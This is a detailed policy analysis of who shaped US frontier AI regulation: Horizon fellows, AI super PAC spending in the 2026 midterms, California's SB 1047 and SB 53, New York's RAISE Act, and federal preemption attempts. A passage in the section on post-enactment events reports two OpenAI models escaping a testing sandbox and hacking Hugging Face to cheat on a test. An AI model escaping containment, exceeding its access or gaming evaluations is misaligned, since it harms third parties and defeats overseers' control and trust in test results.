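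Critics told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a stake. He saw such a stake here because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

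Other critics cared more about the policies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and privacy violations. She also thought a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would take up AI only once and devote that effort to "speculative science fiction."

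Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs or choose which office they joined. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active role in selecting or placing fellows. He denied that money was the motive and argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller companies. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

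The claim about screening is the least convincing part of the reply. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. But the idea that the network served the labs' interests also has a problem, because the labs disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners."

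Nobody in the article traced a clause in a bill to a fellow, and the senators' offices said that members and senior staff made the decisions, so the article is weak evidence that the fellows influenced policy. It does show that a donor can put people close to the drafting of laws for about the cost of a year of Anthropic's lobbying.

### Who paid for the 2026 midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on elections. Much of that money went to super PACs, US political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces their strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who wanted stricter rules, and supported friendly ones in both parties. Politicians who fear such a fund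 may change their positions before it spends anything.

Leading the Future tried to do the same for AI. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to push for light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*.

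Public First started a few months later to oppose it and to support binding rules for frontier labs. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The gift may still help the nonprofit's campaigns, because a large gift for other work lets a group spend more of its remaining money on them.

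Two newer committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, aim instead to make the AI industry's money a liability for any politician who takes it. Gage calls them "AI populists" because their main concern is who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI-industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Most trackers put both committees on the "pro-safety" side.

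Leading the Future lost support from some donors before November. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A spokesman for Ron Conway, an early donor, said Conway regretted giving. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election money range from about $50 million to more than $180 million, mostly because they measure different things. The largest total is from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

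| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, to super PACs and nonprofits |
| $79 million | Molly White's tracker, in Stan | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $72.3 million | Gage | Reported spending for or against candidates, as of November 6: $27.9 million by the industry side and $44.4 million by safety and populist committees |
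| $63 million | Public First | Its own statement of what it spent |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries |

Gifts exceed spending because donors also gave to nonprofits and some of the money remained unspent. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. The $79 million and $72.3 million figures probably differ because the trackers include different committees. Sledge's figure covers only the primaries and two networks.

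Public First says it spent $63 million, more than the $44.4 million that all the safety and populist committees together reported. The smaller figure covers only independent expenditures, meaning ads and other spending that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat. It excludes staff, lobbying and ads about an issue, which a nonprofit such as Public First Action can also pay for. Money given to another committee may also appear in the filings under that committee's name. In October, for example, Public First gave $3 million to a separate super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California candidate and longtime advocate of AI safety laws.

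Both figures could therefore be right, although filings on candidate spending can't confirm the larger one. The $44.4 million is more useful for comparing the two sides because Gage counts the industry's $27.9 million the same way. On that basis, the safety and populist side outspent the industry side by about 1.6 to 1. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." His claim is close to true of lobbying but not of spending on the election.

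### Bores and the primaries

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's frontier AI law, was running for the open seat. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, although by either count his supporters outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin.

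Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The race may still have made other state legislators more reluctant to sponsor AI bills. Nobody has measured that effect, and the publicity may have had the opposite one. Sledge suggests that the race pushed the industry to seek less public attention.

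Both leading candidates were Democrats, so a national swing between the parties can't explain the result. That makes the race a better test of what money can do than most of the November races. The safety side had much more money and still lost, though voters may have had many reasons to prefer Lasher.

### The general election

By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin took this as a sign of how far the group had strayed from its original mission.

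Spending on safe seats produces high win rates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake had an overall success rate of about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future's candidates lost all three competitive general election races that Gage lists for the group. The most expensive was South Carolina's Senate race, where two of the group's committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The group's other two candidates were Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Another pro-industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed three Republican Senate candidates, including Susan Collins of Maine, and all three lost.

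Public First's results split by party, as the table of both networks' main races shows. It leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Wiener | Won: Pete Ricketts. Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |

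All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. In Nebraska, Ricketts faced an independent instead of a Democrat, and cryptocurrency groups spent almost $13.5 million against that opponent.

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party predicts these results better than the source of the AI money does. Leading the Future's defeats are also weak evidence that voters punished its candidates for taking AI money, because many Republicans without such money lost too.

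The populist committees had the best record. Gage reports that all six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican in Ohio's Senate race, so the targets were ten people, nearly all Republicans. In a wave election, many close races go the same way for the same reason, so these losses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

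Ohio also shows that a win can be weak evidence of a committee's own contribution. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, but Brown won. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending by mid-October. It's hard to credit a much smaller sum with winning the seat when $64 million failed to hold it.

The wave doesn't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that year. But a single race can't show that the committee caused his defeat. Researchers could learn more by testing whether the committees' targets lost more ground than similar candidates the committees ignored.

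Voters' views on AI could have affected the elections even without super PACs. On election day, voters voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The elections have not yet changed any law, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

### Whose money was it?

*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the midterm spending as a sign of political divisions within the AI industry, and Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's gifts as industry money. Safety advocates could match Leading the Future partly because a frontier lab and its employees had become rich and wanted regulation. To that extent, the campaign supports the argument for building frontier models, since a safety-minded lab can pay for political work that small nonprofits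 can't.

That money probably came with limits. Anthropic decided how Public First Action could use its $40 million, and a lab is unlikely to keep funding a campaign for rules that would stop it from building AI. Groups that want an international halt therefore can't assume that a safety-minded lab will fund them.

But the political advantage came from wealth, and building a frontier model is only one way to get rich. Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave two of Leading the Future's largest gifts, invest in AI companies but don't train frontier models. On the other side, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Chris Larsen funded a committee allied with Public First. Politico put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023, more than 400 times Anthropic's $40 million.

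## Who shaped the frontier AI laws of California and New York?

The first American laws on frontier AI came from the states. California's legislature publishes an analysis of each major version of a bill, so anyone can compare the drafts and see who asked for the changes.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. Bores and a state senator, Andrew Gounardes, wrote New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it.

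### SB 1047 and the veto

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea or helped write the text. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues. None of them trains frontier models, and no lab had asked for the bill.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, test it for catastrophic uses, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), fines for causing serious harm or an imminent danger could have reached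 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the matter. Wiener agreed that this would be ideal but doubted that Congress would act, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He added that the bill would require large labs only to do the testing they had already promised to do.

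Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it to drop a planned new regulator and to let the state penalize developers only after their models caused harm, rather than enforce safety standards in advance. In August Wiener removed the regulator, though a smaller state board remained, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. He credited Anthropic for some of the changes. Amodei then told Newsom that the company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but was not certain.

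Anthropic's dated request, a matching amendment and an acknowledgment from the bill's author are good evidence that the lab influenced SB 1047. However, Anthropic used its influence to narrow the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 despite the company's support.

In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That can't have been his main reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers. The bigger difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have required companies to take safety measures, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do. Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. The center had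 an interest in that explanation, since its sister organization was one of SB 1047's sponsors, but KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* also describes SB 1047 as the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists in the year of the veto, and reports that the bill made Nancy Pelosi nervous.

### The working group and the expansion of SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. None of the three worked for a frontier lab, but they weren't allies of the safety groups either, and Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

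The group published its final report in June 2025. Following the principle of "trust but verify," it recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that independent outsiders assess the models.

At that point SB 53 only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0 in that form. On July 9 Wiener added requirements for transparency and incident reporting, drawing on the working group's report. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, this time with the Secure AI Project, another nonprofit. Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it in a statement by Encode AI (2025).

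Both sides of the debate over SB 53 judged the bill against the report. The Secure AI Project matched each provision to a passage in the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations quoted other passages in a letter to show where the bill departed from the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted the letter in July.

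The committee then made the bill stricter. Wiener agreed to yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which the committee justified by citing the working group and the RAISE Act. He also agreed to count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. It took that threshold from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier, and the public record contains no more direct evidence of a lab's influence.

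### What changed in September

Most of the retreat came in amendments dated September 5, 2025, about a week before the legislature's final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that their purpose was "to address opposition concerns." The table compares the bill as it stood after the July committee hearing with the version that became law. "Chamber coalition" means the Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations that signed its July letter.

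| Provision | July 2025 | Final law | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, for repeated and knowing violations that endanger life | $1 million per violation | Opponents, whom the committee does not name |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Opponents, against the working group's advice on outside assessment |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees responsible for handling critical safety risks | Chamber coalition, which objected to covering contractors as employees |
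| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Opponents; the lower figure came from Anthropic's proposal |
| Power to redefine which companies the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from the state technology department | Chamber coalition |
| Risks from models a company uses internally | Company publishes its assessments | Company sends the state confidential summaries | Chamber coalition, which wanted less public detail |
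| Reports on new models | Results of risk assessments, with the reasoning | Summaries, which can be part of documents that labs already publish | Chamber coalition |
| Loss of control that companies must report | Cases causing death, injury or loss of property | Cases causing death or injury | Chamber coalition, which wanted narrower definitions |
| Theft of a model's weights | Company reports any case | Company reports cases causing death or injury | Chamber coalition, as above |
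| Federal rules as a substitute | No provision | State may accept federal rules that are at least as strict | OpenAI had asked for something broader |

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI proposed that California treat a company as compliant once it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US agency. OpenAI had just announced plans to sign the European code and had already committed to testing with the US agency, so under this proposal it would probably have met California's requirements without doing anything more. Under the final law, signing the European code does not count toward compliance, and a federal rule counts only if it is as strict as California's.

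The maximum fine fell from $10 million in the July text to $1 million in the final law, so the companies did very well on the penalty by the measure of preference attainment. On a scale from zero to $10 million, a company that wanted no fine scores 0.9 and a group that wanted the July maximum scores 0.1. But enforcement weakened less than that cut suggests. Under the July text, the $10 million applied only to a second violation of the worst kind, and a company that unknowingly published a required document late risked at most $10,000. The final law replaced these tiers with a single cap of $1 million, under which each fine depends on the severity of the violation. The trade associations complained that a paperwork error could now cost a company the full $1 million.

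The final text, by contrast, cut whistleblower protections further than the coalition had asked. The coalition's letter objected to defining contractors as employees and suggested a separate category that would still protect them. The September text left them out, so the law does not protect an outside tester who finds something alarming. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection. The Center for AI Safety points out that California's general whistleblower law still covers every employee who reports a legal violation, including a violation of SB 53. Contractors therefore lost the most, along with ordinary employees who want to report a danger that breaks no law.

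The trade associations didn't get everything they wanted. They had asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could fine a company, but legislators didn't include a correction period. They also wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The working group had likewise warned against thresholds based on the developer, but legislators kept one and raised it.

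The September text matches the coalition's July letter, and the committee itself attributed the cuts to the opposition, so business lobbying probably caused many of them. How much the frontier labs contributed is less clear. Several belong to the associations that signed the letter, but so do many companies that train no frontier models, and the coalition wrote of "competing viewpoints in industry." OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in its own name, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

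### Was Anthropic's endorsement decisive?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. By then the Senate had passed the early version unanimously, and two Assembly committees had approved the expanded bill 12 to 0 and 10 to 0 in July. The September cuts had been public for three days. The full legislature passed the bill within about a week, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

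The legislature was therefore very likely to pass SB 53 with or without Anthropic. The main obstacle was the governor, who had vetoed Wiener's last attempt, and a lab's support may well have made it easier for him to sign. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said the company had helped "bring industry to the table," so it may also have done useful work before it announced its position, though the public record doesn't show what that work was.

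But Newsom had other reasons to sign. The bill followed the advice of experts he had chosen, and the September amendments had removed much of what companies disliked. After the signing, even Meta called the law "a positive step." Before the signing, the Center for AI Safety predicted that Newsom would probably approve the bill because it was limited to transparency and relied on his working group. It mentioned Anthropic's endorsement only afterwards. This fits Leicht's view that SB 53 would probably have become law anyway. The endorsement helped but probably wasn't decisive.

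Anthropic also had little success in making the bill stronger. When it endorsed SB 53, it said that the computing threshold had gaps and that it wanted more detailed testing requirements, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. The legislature passed the bill without closing those gaps. A lab that has already announced its support has little left to bargain with, and legislators had almost no time left in the session.

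### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Hinton and Bengio supported the New York bill. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that.

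No frontier lab campaigned for the bill. Anthropic took no official position, but Clark publicly criticized the bill as too broad and possibly risky for smaller companies. Gounardes replied that it did not cover small companies.

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Hochul waited until December before proposing to replace nearly the whole text with the language of SB 53. The bill's sponsors restored some of the original text in negotiations. Hochul signed the bill that month, while the Trump administration was pressing states not to regulate AI, and the legislature enacted the agreed changes in 2026.

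The rewrite removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the fines by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. The bill's authors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but repeated that they would prefer a federal law.

The cuts that companies had won in California therefore also helped them in New York. Once Newsom had signed a weaker law, Hochul had a ready-made text that the industry was already preparing to obey, which made a stricter New York law much harder to defend. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, compared the two measures while the RAISE Act was still on Hochul's desk and concluded that California had finished first by giving up provisions on safety and liability.

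Leading the Future's campaign against Bores began after the legislature had passed the bill, so it can't have affected what he originally proposed. It may have influenced the governor's rewrite of the bill, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### Who created the laws, and who limited them

One reading of this history is that nonprofits created laws that no lab had proposed. The sponsors say so, and Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes a campaign of several years led by Wiener and the three groups. The dates support that account. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, already required developers to write safety protocols and publish redacted copies. Anthropic proposed a transparency law 17 months later, two days before Wiener announced the expansion of SB 53. Altman had asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but no lab brought a frontier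 safety bill to the California legislature.

The other reading is that companies decided how far the laws would go, and that the laws mostly require what labs had already promised. The two sides agree on the facts. Encode said SB 53 "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalize practices it and many other labs already followed. Labs had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023. If a law requires a company to publish its safety framework but specifies only the topics it must cover, the company sets its own standard.

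SB 53 has more substance than that suggests, because a company can now be fined for breaking its published framework, whereas breaking a voluntary promise risks embarrassment. Anthropic made the best argument for why this matters in its letter: without a law, labs that build more powerful models could have growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Sponsors also have reasons to describe a bill as modest, and opponents have reasons to describe it as burdensome. Wiener said that with SB 1047, too, he was only asking labs to keep their promises, but most of them fought it.

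Parts of SB 53 also go beyond what the labs had promised. The labs must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and report certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The deception-reporting requirement is the first of its kind in the world, according to Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

The two readings are compatible, because nonprofits, academics and sympathetic legislators determined that there would be a law and which subjects it would cover, while business opposition and two governors determined how strict it would be. This history counts against the access claim, since groups that build no AI models sponsored the California bills and academics wrote the report that both sides quoted. It supports the weight claim better, since nearly every late change favored the companies. But that influence came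 mainly from organized business and the threat of a veto, and it worked against regulation. There is much less evidence that a lab with a frontier model could use its standing to make a bill stricter.

The labs may have done more for these laws by writing safety frameworks than by lobbying. Without these frameworks, the sponsors would have had no existing practice to turn into law, and opponents could more easily have called a bill that asked for something new unworkable.

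### After the laws took effect

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the companies have reported.

The law's limits became obvious in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Wiener called that a mistake. The final law requires a report on loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The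 July 2025 text also included damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, so it might have covered the hack. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, but a less forthcoming company could keep the next one secret.

A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was doubtful that legislators could still act on it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails," according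 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside labs, kill switches and wider incident reporting. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The evidence had changed by then, because AI models had broken into other people's systems. Neither the bill's sponsors nor Anthropic could have persuaded him of that danger in 2024, but the sponsors' early work gave him a detailed proposal to return to.

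The order does not by itself impose any of these measures on the labs. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer California laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom companies may choose to use, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires a lab to be audited. Moses also cites an estimate that only about 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, which suggests that a few more could make a noticeable difference.

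Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in 2026, joining California and New York, and all three laws are built on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out California's SB 53, says that law inspired the other two.

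The later jobs of that report's contributors give an idea of where people with such expertise go. Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, to OpenAI. Two of the writers have joined Coefficient Giving, and another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' incident reports.

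## Who has prevailed in Congress?

Congress has passed no binding safety law for frontier models, so most of the evidence about influence there comes from proposals that failed. The clearest comparison comes from the debate over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. Most of the large AI companies supported preemption, and most safety groups opposed it.

### The ten-year moratorium

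In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulates AI models or automated decisions, and it put no duties on developers in exchange. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, because a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect spending or revenue. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

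The opposition was less united than that vote suggests. Two days earlier, Cruz had agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and moved to strike the whole clause. Once the clause was clearly lost, almost every senator, including Cruz, voted to strike it. The contest had been over a few Republican votes, since the party held 53 seats and could lose only three.

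The compromise is the best evidence of whose objections mattered, because it shows what Cruz thought he had to concede. Child-safety groups got an exemption, and so did musicians and other performers. The performers' exemption was a home-state matter for Blackburn because Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against AI copies of singers' voices. When she withdrew from the compromise, she said the clause could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." Cruz offered no exemption for laws about catastrophic risk.

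State officials had the most direct influence on Republican senators. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose the moratorium in May, 260 state legislators followed in June, and 17 Republican governors wrote four days before the vote. Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbied and helped to organize the opposition. Their side won, but the compromise suggests that Cruz did not see these groups as the obstacle to a majority.

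Anthropic broke with the rest of the industry. In a newspaper essay that June, Amodei called the moratorium too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. This made it harder for supporters to argue that every AI developer needed the moratorium, which is the kind of political cover Leicht describes. But the moratorium would probably have failed without Anthropic's opposition, because Blackburn's reasons had nothing to do with frontier models and the governors would have objected to losing their powers whatever a lab thought.

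### What supporters of preemption offered next

Republican leaders tried again within months. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language in November 2025. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the final bill did not include it.

Trump then signed an executive order in December that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, and the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, responded the next day that only Congress could preempt the states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move towards preemption since December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy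 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The next proposal offered safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but not from regulating how people use them. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

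Much of the draft's text on frontier AI came from the state laws it would have replaced. Its revenue threshold matches the one in California's SB 53, as does its definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers risks that could kill or injure more than 50 people. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. So the nonprofits that sponsored the California bills had some influence on the federal text through the states, even though they opposed the draft's preemption clause.

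ARI's president, the former congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing floor into a ceiling, preventing states from adding stricter rules. ARI had already bought ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption.

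Obernolte and Trahan kept preemption in the version they formally introduced, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan has not yet released the revised text.

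Trahan's new position is almost exactly what the safety groups had asked for, and the dated ads and statements show that they asked first. But the change came two weeks after an election in which Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. Trahan no longer needed to concede as much to Republicans, and many Democrats already disliked preemption. The groups may have kept the issue open until the balance of power changed, but no public record attributes the revision to them.

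### The Senate's bargain

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a larger exchange. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

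The commerce secretary might also have been able to make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The power to block releases would have gone well beyond the state laws, since the governors of California and New York had both rejected bans on releasing unreasonably risky models.

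Five days after Rozen's story, 20 organizations sent Senate leaders a letter (ARI, 2026). Safety groups signed it alongside consumer and family groups such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, but no lab did. The signatories wanted mandatory federal safety standards, independent audits of the models, and no limit on states' right to go further. The duty of care only partly met the demand for mandatory standards, because each company would largely decide how to satisfy it. The preemption clause contradicted the demand on states' rights.

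The senators never reached a deal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Cruz had already canceled a committee vote planned for before the August recess and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The two leading Democrats, Amy Klobuchar and Maria Cantwell, wanted government experts to test models, and Cantwell specified the national laboratories. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had called the bill the most likely route to action that year. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

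Disagreement between the parties is enough to explain the failure. Rozen's sources included a lobbyist involved in the negotiations, so at least one outside interest had access, but the article does not identify the lobbyist's client. No public evidence shows that either the labs or the letter caused the breakdown.

| Attempt | What states would lose | What developers would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
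| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal money, and lawsuits over their laws | Nothing | State laws remain unless a court or Congress overrides them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Published safety frameworks and daily fines | Became the FRONTIER Act, still pending |
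| Senate talks, September 2026 | Laws on certain catastrophic risks | Duty of care, and a federal power to block releases | Talks stalled |
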